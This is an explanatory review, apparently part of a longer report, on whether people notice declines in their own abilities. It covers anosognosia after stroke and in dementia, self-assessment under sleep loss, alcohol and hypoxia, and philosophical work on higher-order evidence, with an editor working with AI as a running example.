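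In a second study, 70 students described themselves and people in general at nine stages of life. They expected to follow the common pattern, but with less decline. They thought people in general become less open to new experiences between their late twenties and their seventies, dropping 2.55 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but expected a drop of 1.30 for themselves. Both samples were small, but the result fits the optimism of Molouki's students.

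The largest recent study concerns beliefs about people in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. Participants had a fair idea of which characteristics change most, as their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the net changes in the surveys. But they placed all five major personality traits among the seven most stable characteristics, while in the surveys these traits changed about as much as many of the others. Conscientiousness, for example, changed more over a lifetime than self-esteem or life satisfaction.

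The participants did not predict their own futures. Wright and colleagues point out that people usually expect others to change more than themselves, so questions about the self might have revealed an even larger error. The study also compared characteristics with one another, so it shows that people overestimate how stable personality is relative to other characteristics, but not how much change they expect in absolute terms. The result cannot be extended to judgment either, because participants thought that cognitive ability changes more than most characteristics, and the comparison with the surveys left cognitive ability out.

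### Deciding whether to guard against change

A person can decide whether to prepare for a change in her judgment without knowing whether the illusion is real. Suppose the editor thinks her editing in five years has a 25% chance of being clearly worse, a 25% chance of being clearly better, and a 50% chance of being about the same. No change is a reasonable best guess, but by her own estimate she is as likely to change as not. She would be wrong to conclude that she won't change just because she can't say how she will.

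She could set aside a dozen marked-up manuscripts now as a baseline, which would take an afternoon and help her recognise either kind of change. If she feels sure that she will only improve, she should remember that most of the students whose ratings fell had probably not expected them to fall.

She has less reason to bind herself to her present judgment, for example by promising always to edit by this year's rules. Her judgment may change because she has learned something, and the promise would then hold her to the worse standard.

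## Why are some patients unaware of their own disability?

Brain damage can take away an ability without the person realizing it, even when the loss is as obvious as a paralysed arm. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a clinical description of CR, a woman whose left side was paralysed. She never brought up the problem, and whenever someone asked about her left arm, she said it could move perfectly well. If they asked her to move it, she would try, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result, even though the arm had not moved.

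In its usual neurological sense, anosognosia is unawareness of one's own disability caused by brain damage or disease. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named it in 1914, from Greek words for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". His patients had hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body. Gainotti (2026) points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that Babinski realized the term was general enough to apply to many other disabilities. Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders* how researchers have since extended it to cognitive, behavioural and psychiatric symptoms.

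People can even be unaware that they are blind. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain leaves a person blind, but she insists that she can see. She may walk into furniture, describe people who are not in the room, and blame her mistakes on poor lighting. Relatives or nurses sometimes take days to discover that she is blind. The syndrome is very rare, so most research on unawareness of disability concerns hemiplegia.

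### Diagnosis and prevalence

Doctors often diagnose anosognosia for hemiplegia with a four-point scale that Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published in 1986. It records how much prompting a patient needs before acknowledging the paralysis.

| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | In answer to a general question about their health |
| 1 | Only in answer to a question about the strength of their limbs |
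| 2 | Only after the examiner has demonstrated it |
| 3 | Never |

Estimates of how often patients have anosognosia, or unawareness of their own paralysis, after damage to the right side of the brain, which controls the left side of the body, range from 15% to 54.1%. The figure depends on how researchers test for it, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025). A patient who scores 1 on a test may know about her paralysis but be more worried about her pain, so a study that counts her will find a higher rate than one that counts only scores of 2 or more. Answers can also change within minutes, and patients who have had the same interview several times may learn which answers the examiner wants.

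Patients' awareness of their disability also depends on how long ago they had the stroke. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and significant weakness on the left side. They found anosognosia in 32% after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

Interviews may miss anosognosia in patients with damage to the left hemisphere, which often impairs language. A test called the VATA-M avoids much of this difficulty by showing patients drawings of everyday actions that need both hands or both legs and asking how well they could do each one. The examiner compares their answers with a caregiver's. Using this test, researchers found signs of anosognosia in 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage.

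### Denial and indifference

Anosognosia, or unawareness of a disability, differs from indifference to it. Babinski used a separate word, anosodiaphoria, for the indifference of patients who agree that an arm is paralysed but do not seem to mind. Indifference can outlast unawareness, and it also occurs in dementia. In 2011 Mario Mendez and Jill Shapira described a lack of concern about being ill in people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often affects personality and behaviour first.

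Anosognosia is harder to distinguish from psychological denial, in which people refuse to accept a painful fact in order to protect themselves. Babinski suspected that denial played a part, because some of his patients had spent years dreading the paralysis they now ignored. In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn asked patients' relatives what the patients had been like before they fell ill. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than patients who knew about their deficits. But the relatives had already seen how the patients reacted to the stroke, which could have influenced their memories.

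Several facts count against denial as the main cause. Vocat and colleagues note that anosognosia almost never follows damage to nerves outside the brain, though such damage can cause equally disabling paralysis. Several studies failed to find a typical personality among patients with anosognosia, and in Vocat and colleagues' study, anosognosia was unrelated to optimism or mood. Denial also can't easily explain why cold water in the ear sometimes makes a patient briefly aware of her paralysis.

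Emotion may still contribute. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested whether inducing positive or negative emotions changed patients' awareness of their paralysis. The examiner gave encouraging or discouraging comments on how patients were doing, and only the discouraging comments improved awareness. This is surprising if patients are unaware because they are avoiding distress, since more distress should then make them more defensive. A related proposal is that the stroke damages the brain's ability to regulate emotion, so patients find the truth unusually hard to bear. That would explain why brain damage matters, but Besharati's result would be surprising for the same reason.

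### Mistaking an intention for a movement

Some patients do not merely overlook their paralysis, but claim to have made a movement that never happened. Comparator theories explain this as a fault in the way people normally monitor their movements. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe the normal process, which has four steps:

1. A person intends to move, and the motor system generates a command.
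2. A copy of the command is the basis for a prediction of how the movement will feel and look.
3. A mechanism called the comparator checks this prediction against feedback from the senses.
4. If the two differ by enough, the person becomes aware that something went wrong.

On this account, people's sense of having moved comes mainly from the prediction. If feedback never contradicts that prediction, they think the movement went as planned.

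Researchers have used this model to explain anosognosia in three ways. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients no longer form an intention to move, so they make no prediction that the arm's stillness could contradict. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed that patients still form the intention and the prediction but do not register the missing movement, perhaps because they lack feedback from the limb. Anna Berti and her colleagues also thought that patients still form intentions, but that the comparator itself is damaged.

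| Account | Does the patient intend to move? | Why is there no error signal? | Could she feel that she had moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | No | Nothing was predicted | Hard to explain |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Yes | Feedback is missing or ignored | Yes |
| Berti | Yes | The comparator is damaged | Yes |

Muscle recordings have given mixed results on whether patients intend to move their paralysed limbs. People normally tense muscles on both sides of the chest when they squeeze with one hand. In 1994 Heilman's group found that a man with anosognosia tensed neither side when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, as if he did not intend to squeeze. However, he may not have been fully paralysed, and Berti's group questioned whether he had anosognosia at all. When they asked another patient to reach with her paralysed arm, the muscles at the back of her neck became active, which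 suggests that she was trying.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested more directly whether patients mistake an intention for a movement. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand and believed it was their own left hand. Sometimes the researchers told the patient to move the hand, sometimes they said someone else would move it, and sometimes the patient expected no movement. The researchers then asked whether the hand had moved.

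When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had been trying to move it. If they had expected someone else to move it, they could tell that it hadn't moved. Patients without anosognosia did not make this mistake. Since the patients with anosognosia could see that the hand was still in the other conditions, neither poor attention to the left side nor a general inability to notice when something contradicts an expectation can explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that intentions contribute to the illusion, but four patients are too few to show how often this happens.

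Other experiments suggest that patients can still plan movements of the paralysed arm. In one, people said how they would grip a handle at various angles. Eight patients with anosognosia were about as accurate as ten paralysed patients without it, and their answers matched actual grips about 80% of the time. In another, the neuropsychologist Francesca Garbarini and her colleagues asked patients to draw lines with the good hand and, at the same time, circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand drew nothing, but the lines became oval, as they do when healthy people draw with both hands. Heilman's theory therefore looks unlikely to explain most cases.

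### Why the belief survives the evidence

A faulty comparator might explain why CR thought she had just moved her arm, but not why a patient still believes she can walk after she has fallen out of bed and her doctors have told her she is paralysed. In 2005, Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart addressed this with a two-factor theory adapted from work on delusions.

The first factor prevents the patient from experiencing the paralysis in the normal way. It could be a faulty comparator, loss of feeling in the limb, or neglect, a common effect of right-hemisphere stroke in which people fail to attend to things on their left. The second factor impairs her ability to evaluate beliefs, so she doesn't reject the idea that she can move when other evidence contradicts it. A patient with only the first problem might not feel the paralysis but would work it out from the fall or accept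 the doctor's word. If she had only the second, she would be bad at revising false beliefs, but she would feel that her arm was not moving and have no reason to believe she could move it.

Vocat and colleagues found that anosognosia was more common in patients who had both neglect and a poor sense of where their limbs were than in patients with only one of these problems or neither. This supports the idea that deficits combine to produce anosognosia. But both deficits affect perception, so the finding is not direct evidence of a separate problem with evaluating beliefs.

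Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) looked for such a problem in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*. They asked 11 paralysed patients with anosognosia how well they could do an everyday task that needs two hands, such as putting on gloves. The patients then tried the task, rated how well they had done it, and again estimated how well they could do it. They did one task with the objects on their right and another with the objects on their left, the side that neglect affects.

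Most patients admitted that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. On the right, most then kept their new predictions close to what they had just seen. On the left, most raised their predictions again, although they had rated the failed attempt only moments earlier. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

new prediction = old prediction + *w* × (rating of the attempt − old prediction)

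Here *w* is the weight the patient gives to her rating of her latest attempt. If she predicts 8 out of 10 and then rates her attempt 2, her next prediction will be 2 if *w* is 1, and 6.5 if *w* is 0.25. For tasks on the left, a *w* based on the severity of neglect fitted patients' predictions better than one based on their stated confidence. Neglect therefore seems to have affected how much patients learned from a failure rather than whether they noticed it. This explanation is tentative because there were few patients and each did only one task on each side.

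The largest study of the brain damage involved also suggests that several things have to go wrong. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared brain scans from 174 patients with right-hemisphere damage, 95 with anosognosia and 79 who knew they were paralysed. The researchers mapped the damaged tissue and estimated which long-distance connections the damage had cut. They allowed for differences in age, lesion size, neglect and memory, among other things.

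Patients' unawareness of their disability was associated with damage to three brain networks. One helps to control and monitor movement, another directs attention to important events, and the third, part of the limbic system, is involved in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself. Damage to any one network did not fully explain the condition. The best-fitting model combined damage to brain tissue with the loss of connections in all three. The data were more than 150 times as likely under that model as under one that used only the patients' age, lesion size and clinical test results.

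This fits a theory with more than one factor, though not specifically the one Davies and his colleagues proposed. The scans show where the damage was, but researchers have to infer its effect on a patient's thinking from other studies. Pacella and colleagues suggest that patients have trouble both monitoring their movements and updating their beliefs about themselves, so their beliefs from before the stroke continue to dominate.

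### What patients partly know

Many patients are unaware of only some of their problems. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* reports on 57 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two the reverse. Other patients know that a leg is paralysed but not that an arm is. A general loss of insight would not produce these combinations. Comparator theories can explain them if people have separate comparators for different functions. Two-factor theory can too, because a patient whose experience of one disability is normal has no false belief about it to evaluate.

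Patients may also act in ways that contradict what they say. Some insist they can walk but never try to get out of bed, while others admit they are paralysed and then try to stand up. Beccherle and colleagues describe a man with anosognosia whose doctor injected his left arm with harmless salt water, saying that it would paralyse the arm for a few minutes. The man then reported that the arm was not moving. The same trick did not work on his good right arm, so he had not just believed whatever the doctor told him. He may have known in some way that his left arm was paralysed, and found it easier to admit once he had a harmless explanation.

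The wording of a question can also affect patients' answers. In 2004 Anthony Marcel and his colleagues asked patients how well they could do various things in their present state, and how well the examiner could do them if he were in that state. Some patients overestimated their own ability but answered realistically about the examiner. Both answers depend on the same facts about the patient's body, so these patients must have had some of the information they needed to judge their own ability.

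*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 stroke patients without it. It confirmed that those with anosognosia showed more awareness of their own paralysis when the question took another person's point of view. This does not mean that they could judge other people's disabilities accurately. In a second experiment, which asked about the abilities of someone playing another patient, the patients with anosognosia tended to do worse than the comparison group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The point of view made no difference in that experiment.

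### Regaining awareness

In 2009 Fotopoulou and three colleagues reported that one severely affected woman regained awareness of her paralysis as soon as she watched a video of herself, and that the awareness lasted. In the video, an examiner asked her to reach for his hand with her left hand. She reached with her right and, when he prompted her again, did nothing. Her mood became much worse after she watched the video, and she later said that she had kept hoping she could move.

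The video may have helped because she saw herself from the outside, or because she watched it later, when she was no longer trying to move and so had no prediction to mistake for a movement. The researchers could not separate these explanations because she had recovered completely. Either way, she could see on the screen that her arm was still, without having to monitor her own movements.

Other attempts at treatment have had less clear results. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found nine studies published since 2006, with 24 cases in total and no randomized trials.

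| Method | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, 2009 | 1 | Immediate, lasting awareness |
| Watching videos, 2015 | 2 | Improved awareness |
| Watching videos, 2024 | 1 | Dramatic improvement, then relapse |
| Trying tasks and analysing the errors, 2015 | 4 | Improved awareness |
| Cold or warm water in the ear, 2013 | 1 | Brief improvement |

The patient who relapsed had found the videos so distressing that he eventually tried to avoid them. Most patients also recover without treatment, so a gradual improvement in one or two people is weak evidence that a treatment worked. The 2009 case is more persuasive because the change was immediate.

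Putting water in the ear stimulates the vestibular system, which controls balance. Long before the 2013 case, small studies had reported that this could briefly relieve anosognosia. One explanation is that the stimulation activates nearby brain areas involved in monitoring movement. The effect soon wears off, so it is more useful as evidence about the causes of anosognosia than as a treatment. It shows that at least some patients can recognize their paralysis while the brain damage remains.

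### Dementia and the "petrified self"

People with Alzheimer's disease may be unaware that their memory is failing. Daniel Mograbi, Richard Brown and Robin Morris proposed in 2009 that these patients have a "petrified self", because they no longer update their knowledge of themselves. A woman might notice that she has forgotten a name and be upset. But if she can't form a lasting memory of the lapse, it won't change her general opinion of her memory, which still dates from before she became ill.

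This would make it impossible for her to detect a change by comparing past and present. If her ideas of her memory today and ten years ago both come from the same old knowledge, they will be nearly the same however much her memory has declined.

Stanley Klein and his colleagues described a case in 2003 that fits the theory. A woman with Alzheimer's disease rated her own personality, and her ratings were closer to her family's description of her before the illness than to their description of her at the time. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because some people with severe amnesia know that their memory is poor. Unawareness in dementia probably has several causes, as it does after a stroke.

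### Comparing patients with informants

Researchers usually measure unawareness in dementia by asking a patient and an informant, often a spouse or adult child, the same questions about the patient's difficulties. They then subtract one total from the other:

discrepancy = informant's rating of difficulty − patient's rating of difficulty

A large positive score suggests that the patient is underestimating the problem. But the score treats the informant as correct, and it really combines two errors:

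discrepancy = (true difficulty − patient's rating) + (informant's rating − true difficulty)

Suppose a man's true level of difficulty is 30, but he rates it 20 and his wife rates it 45. The discrepancy is 25 points, but only 10 come from his underestimate. The other 15 come from her overestimate.

Informants can be wrong for many reasons. A wife who is exhausted or depressed by caring for her husband may exaggerate his difficulties, while a son who visits once a month may miss them. An informant also has to remember how the patient used to be, and may adjust to a slow decline without noticing it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking patients to predict their score on a memory test and then giving them the test. This shows how well patients judge their performance on that test, but not how well they judge their memory in daily life. Informants can also help healthy people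 assess themselves, with similar limits.

### What this means for people without brain damage

Anosognosia shows that having a disability and knowing about it depend on partly separate processes. It also shows that a person can notice a failure without changing her opinion of what she can do. An editor could in principle do the same, admitting each mistake a colleague points out while still thinking she rarely makes any.

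But anosognosia is not evidence that she does. These patients have damage to the brain systems that people use to monitor themselves, often to several at once, and there is no reason to assume that a year of working with AI causes similar damage. Even among Vocat and colleagues' patients, about two-thirds were aware of their weakness three days after a stroke. Healthy people miss small errors in their movements, often correcting them without realizing it, but they usually notice large ones. How well they notice changes in their judgment is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by studying healthy people.

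## Do people notice when tiredness, alcohol or lack of oxygen impairs them?

Researchers can impair healthy volunteers for a few hours or days by keeping them awake, giving them alcohol or reducing the oxygen in the air they breathe. Because the researchers cause the impairment, which they would not do with a stroke, they know when it began and how large a dose produced it. They can also test the volunteers beforehand, then compare their self-ratings with their performance as the impairment develops.

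Researchers can conceal whether participants have received alcohol or low-oxygen air by using a placebo drink or supplying normal air through the same mask. Sleep-deprived volunteers know they have not slept, so they may rate themselves lower only because they believe that tired people do badly.

### Two weeks of short nights

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes the best-known experiment on restricted sleep. Thirty-five healthy adults lived in a laboratory and spent 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Every two hours during the day, they took a ten-minute vigilance test, in which they responded as fast as possible whenever a signal appeared. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse. Another 13 people went three nights without sleep.

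Lapses kept increasing over the two weeks in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary for people who plan work schedules, by the end the 6-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had gone one night without sleep, and the 4-hour group about as often as people who had gone two. Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then almost levelled off. The ratings increased by about one point on a standard scale in both groups, compared with more than two points after three nights without sleep. The researchers concluded that participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits.

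This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because participants rated how sleepy they felt, not how well they were performing. Someone can be right that she is no sleepier than last week and still perform worse. Brain recordings give some support to the idea that the sleepiness ratings were accurate, since theta waves, which the researchers used as an objective marker of sleepiness, did not increase more in the groups that slept less. However, the researchers had these recordings for only six people per group. Another possibility is a response shift, in which participants forgot what full alertness felt like after a week of short nights and began to rate themselves against a lower standard.

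Later studies have often, but not always, found a similar levelling. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 4.7 by the fourth day of restricted sleep and was still 4.7 on the seventh. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several experiments in which sleepiness jumped after the first short night and then rose only modestly. In another experiment, sleepiness hardly changed after the first night but increased strongly from the second.

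Performance does not always keep falling when people sleep too little. Soon describes a second experiment from 2003, in which 66 people spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week. The 5-hour and 7-hour groups became slower and then seemed to stabilize, while the 3-hour group kept getting worse. People whose tiredness levels off may therefore sometimes be right that they have stopped declining, but they would be wrong to conclude that they have recovered.

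### Feeling alert and being alert

Group averages cannot show whether a person who feels alert at a given moment is fit to work. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) compared individual alertness ratings with vigilance tests taken within 45 minutes. The 17 participants spent about three weeks without clocks or daylight, on "days" of nearly 43 hours. This schedule let the researchers separate the effect of the body clock from that of time awake. Nine participants had too little time in bed, equivalent to 5.6 hours in every 24.

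| Self-rated alertness (0 to 100) | Vigilance tests with at least one lapse |
|---|---|
| 0 to 22.8 | 94% |
| 53.3 to 62.8 | 80% |
| 73.9 to 78.5 | 73% |
| Highest ratings, from about 89 | 43% |

Participants' ratings of their alertness predicted their performance better than body-clock time, hours awake or lost sleep did. But these ratings alone accounted for only a little over half of the variation in reaction times. Adding the other three measures raised the figure to 73%. When the full model didn't allow for differences between individuals, it accounted for only 40%.

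Ratings were least accurate during the biological night, the hours when the body clock promotes sleep. *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction* (Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues, 2012), a study of 27 young men, also found the largest gap at that time. In Bermudez's experiment, people who were short of sleep could misjudge themselves badly at night even a few hours after waking. A night-shift worker who has just slept may therefore feel more capable than she is.

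People also differ in how much sleep loss affects them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that these differences are stable, like a personality trait. But feeling fine after a bad night may not be a sign of resilience. Leproult (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation*, reported that people differ consistently in how alert they feel and in how well they perform, but that the two are unrelated. The study's performance tests lasted only four minutes, which may have been too short to show a connection. Some other research has found that people whose performance suffers most do feel less alert.

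### Asking people how well they did

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to stay awake for a night or sleep normally. On three occasions the next day, participants took five short tests of attention, arithmetic, memory and similar abilities, and after each test they rated how well they had done.

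As a group, the sleep-deprived participants noticed that they were impaired. Only 51% of their self-ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group, and they did perform slightly worse on most of the tests. Individual self-ratings were much less accurate. They fell in the same half of the rankings as the person's actual performance 55% of the time in the sleep-deprived group and 59% in the rested group, when guessing would give about 50%. Sleep loss may have done little harm to this kind of self-assessment because even rested people were poor at it.

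This measure is crude because it ignores how far people were above or below the middle. Some participants may also have meant that they did well for someone who had not slept. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the sleep-deprived participants only with one another, and the result was almost the same.

Earlier research gave conflicting answers. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies and found that people usually became more cautious in judging their performance when short of sleep. Whether this made their judgments more accurate depended on the task and the study. In one experiment, people who had stayed awake underestimated their performance more on a difficult memory task but judged their performance on a vigilance test more accurately. In another, sleep-deprived people overestimated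 their vigilance more than before.

The evidence that tired people become worse at noticing individual mistakes was more consistent. In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, 27 people on restricted sleep noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them. A separate group who went a whole night without sleep showed no decline. This could mean that impairment is harder to notice after several short nights than after one sleepless night, but the second group had only 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a decline in that group.

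People sometimes judge their impairment correctly. Participants in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* said they had tried harder on an attention test after losing sleep but had done worse, and their scores had fallen. Sundelin and colleagues report that drivers' awareness of their own sleepiness predicts how impaired their driving is. People can also overestimate their impairment. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study in which nurses on a night shift thought they had done worse on a reaction-time test, although their performance had hardly declined.

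### Feeling sober before the effects have gone

After a person drinks, her blood alcohol level rises to a peak and then falls over several hours. Some effects are weaker on the way down than they were at the same level on the way up, which researchers call acute tolerance. It doesn't affect every ability equally, so she may feel less drunk while her coordination or self-control is still impaired, and decide she is ready to drive.

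In *Association of cerebellar and pre-motor cortex gray matter density with subjective intoxication*, people rated their intoxication at 38 on average while their alcohol level was rising and 30 while it was falling. But ratings also fell from 9 to 5 after a placebo, so nearly half of the drop might have been unrelated to alcohol. People may report weaker sensations once they have been in a laboratory for a while.

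Driving does not necessarily improve over the same period. *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability* describes a simulator experiment in which two doses of alcohol produced average blood alcohol levels of 0.04% and 0.07% before the drive. At the higher level, drivers weaved more within their lane, by about 4 centimetres on a standard measure. The weaving got worse as the drive went on after both doses, but not after a placebo.

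People notice some of alcohol's effect but can still be fairly willing to drive. In another simulator experiment, *Effects of Consuming a Low Dose of Alcohol with Mixers*, participants rated their coordination at 82 on a 100-millimetre scale before drinking and 70 afterwards. They expected the alcohol to impair their driving somewhat, but their average willingness to drive was between 61 and 68, depending on the mixer. That willingness might be reasonable after a small dose.

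The clearest evidence of a consequential mistake comes from *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, a randomized trial with 90 social drinkers. They drank beer on one day and wine on another, in either order. Between 39% and 53% passed the legal limit of 0.05% while believing they could still legally drive. Their estimates became less accurate as their alcohol level rose, and people who drank quickly made larger errors.

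The drinkers in this trial had to notice that they felt drunk and also know what 0.05% feels like, which most people have never had a chance to learn. One group found out when they had passed the limit, and estimates were more accurate on the second day. Feedback could explain the improvement, but practice at estimating may also have contributed.

How drunk people feel can still be useful information. According to *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life*, a review of studies in which people reported on their drinking as it happened, how drunk people felt was moderately related to their measured or estimated alcohol levels. How drunk they felt at their peak also helped to predict the harmful consequences of an evening's drinking, even after accounting for their peak alcohol level. The same amount of alcohol affects people differently, and how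 drunk they feel may reflect some of that difference.

### Recognizing a lack of oxygen

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, is especially dangerous for pilots because it can impair their thinking before they realize that their oxygen supply has failed. After it fails, a pilot can still act to save herself for a limited time, called the time of useful consciousness, which depends on the altitude. If she recognizes the problem too late, she may be unable to respond to it.

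In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026) tested 23 people, most of them active pilots, who had never trained to recognize hypoxia. Each breathed through a mask for 15 minutes twice, first normal air and then air with 9% oxygen, which simulates an altitude of about 20,300 feet (6,200 metres). The researchers asked them to say when they first realized they were hypoxic.

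Of the 23 people, 13 reported hypoxia with low oxygen and 5 reported it on normal air. If a person had a 30% chance of being hypoxic, the same starting chance as in the earlier example of a woman who feels fine, reporting hypoxia would raise that chance to about 53%. Not reporting it would lower the chance only to about 19%, which is still far too high for someone flying an aircraft.

Many of the symptoms were poor guides to low oxygen because people also had them on normal air. Confusion or disorientation affected 74% of participants on normal air and 83% on low oxygen. Nausea might be a more useful sign, since it affected nobody on normal air and 30% on low oxygen. However, neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of symptoms tested. Participants rated their breathing as steadily worse with low oxygen. They rated their concentration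 lower than on normal air, but those ratings showed no clear downward trend.

The experiment measured whether people could recognize low oxygen, not whether they could recognize impaired thinking. Participants did no worse on two cognitive tests during hypoxia, possibly because they had practised the tests in the first session. The low-oxygen session always came second, which could also have affected the reports. Anyone who knew that one session would involve low oxygen, and had felt nothing in the first, had reason to expect it in the second.

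### Training people on their own symptoms

Military pilots learn to recognize hypoxia by experiencing it safely, in a low-pressure chamber or through a mask. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* explains that they find out which symptoms they get, in what order and how strongly. They also watch hypoxia impair other people and practise the emergency procedure. A person's most prominent symptoms, sometimes called a hypoxic signature, tend to stay the same for four or five years at a given level of hypoxia. But not everyone remembers them accurately, and NATO recommends refresher training at least every five years.

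Training aircrew to recognize hypoxia seems to help. Hanakova and colleagues cite studies in which only a minority of untrained pilots reliably recognized hypoxia, while more than 90% did so after some courses. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* describes US Air Force records of hypoxia in flight, in which 3.8% of 606 trained aircrew lost consciousness, compared with 94% of 50 untrained aircrew. Training probably doesn't account for all of that difference. The untrained aircrew may have had different jobs and equipment, and an incident in which nobody recognized the hypoxia may have been recorded only because someone passed out.

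Two-thirds of respondents in the same article's survey had recognized hypoxia from their experience in a chamber. But some discovered the problem during a routine inspection of their oxygen equipment, a check that doesn't depend on how the pilot feels.

### Sudden and lasting impairment

Tired people generally know they are sleepy, and drinkers generally know they have been drinking. They have more trouble judging how badly this affects them and whether it is still getting worse. Hypoxia training partly avoids this problem, because a pilot who recognizes her first symptom can go straight to her oxygen supply without estimating how impaired she is.

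People may also find a sudden change easier to notice because they can compare how they feel now with how they felt an hour ago. After ten short nights, a person feels much the same as the day before. If an editor's judgment changed during a year of working with AI, the change would probably be gradual too, and she has no established list of symptoms to check herself against. When she is short of sleep, she can consider not only how she feels but also how many hours she has slept and been awake. In Bermudez's experiment, both numbers improved the predictions of vigilance.

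## What should someone believe on learning that their judgment may have changed?

An editor who realizes she has slept four hours a night all week has a reason to doubt the cuts she made today, even though they still look right to her. Should she become less confident in them, or keep trusting what she sees on the page? Philosophers have debated this kind of question mostly using the example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen.

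### The hypoxia case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the case in which Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, but she has to do some calculations to find out which. She correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, which in this story impairs reasoning without making the pilot feel any different. She also knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

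The gauges and maps are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether Aisha has enough fuel. The altimeter gives her higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable her own reasoning is. A lack of oxygen in her blood would not change how much fuel is in the tank, so it is hard to see why it should affect her opinion about the fuel. Yet it would be reckless to fly out over the Pacific relying on a calculation that half of pilots in her position get wrong.

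Ordinary evidence can also weaken a belief without counting directly against it. Suppose a man thinks a wall is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. He should become less confident, but he can still think his first belief was reasonable given what he knew. The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that Aisha's situation is different, because she has to doubt whether her evidence ever supported her conclusion. The lamp also gives the man no reason to doubt a belief that the wall isn't red, whereas the risk of hypoxia would have cast doubt on either conclusion Aisha could have reached.

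As Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence*, such evidence can matter for one person's beliefs and not for another's. Someone on the ground could see Aisha's readings, know about her altitude, and still be confident that she has enough fuel. The same goes for one person at different times. On Sunday, a scientist thinks that if her experiment gives a certain result on Monday, her hypothesis is very likely true. She thinks this would hold even if someone drugged her coffee on Monday morning, since the drug would affect her and not the experiment. But if she gets that result on Monday and learns that she has been drugged, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. A power surge that upset her instruments would be different, because she could see on Sunday that it would make the result worthless.

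Christensen allows that a perfectly trustworthy memory of what she thought on Sunday might restore her confidence, but the drug could affect her memory too. A note written on Sunday, setting out what each result would mean, would be a safer guide.

### Matching confidence to reliability

Christensen thinks that Aisha should become much less confident, and so does Adam Elga, who introduced the case. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that evidence of hypoxia is evidence that she has broken her own standards of reasoning. That evidence should worry her even if she was lucky and made no mistake.

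Their best argument is about what she may do. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out the dose for a critically ill patient and then learns that he himself has taken a drug that distorts reasoning. The doctor ought to ask someone else to check the dose before he prescribes it, which he would not need to do if he were still entitled to full confidence.

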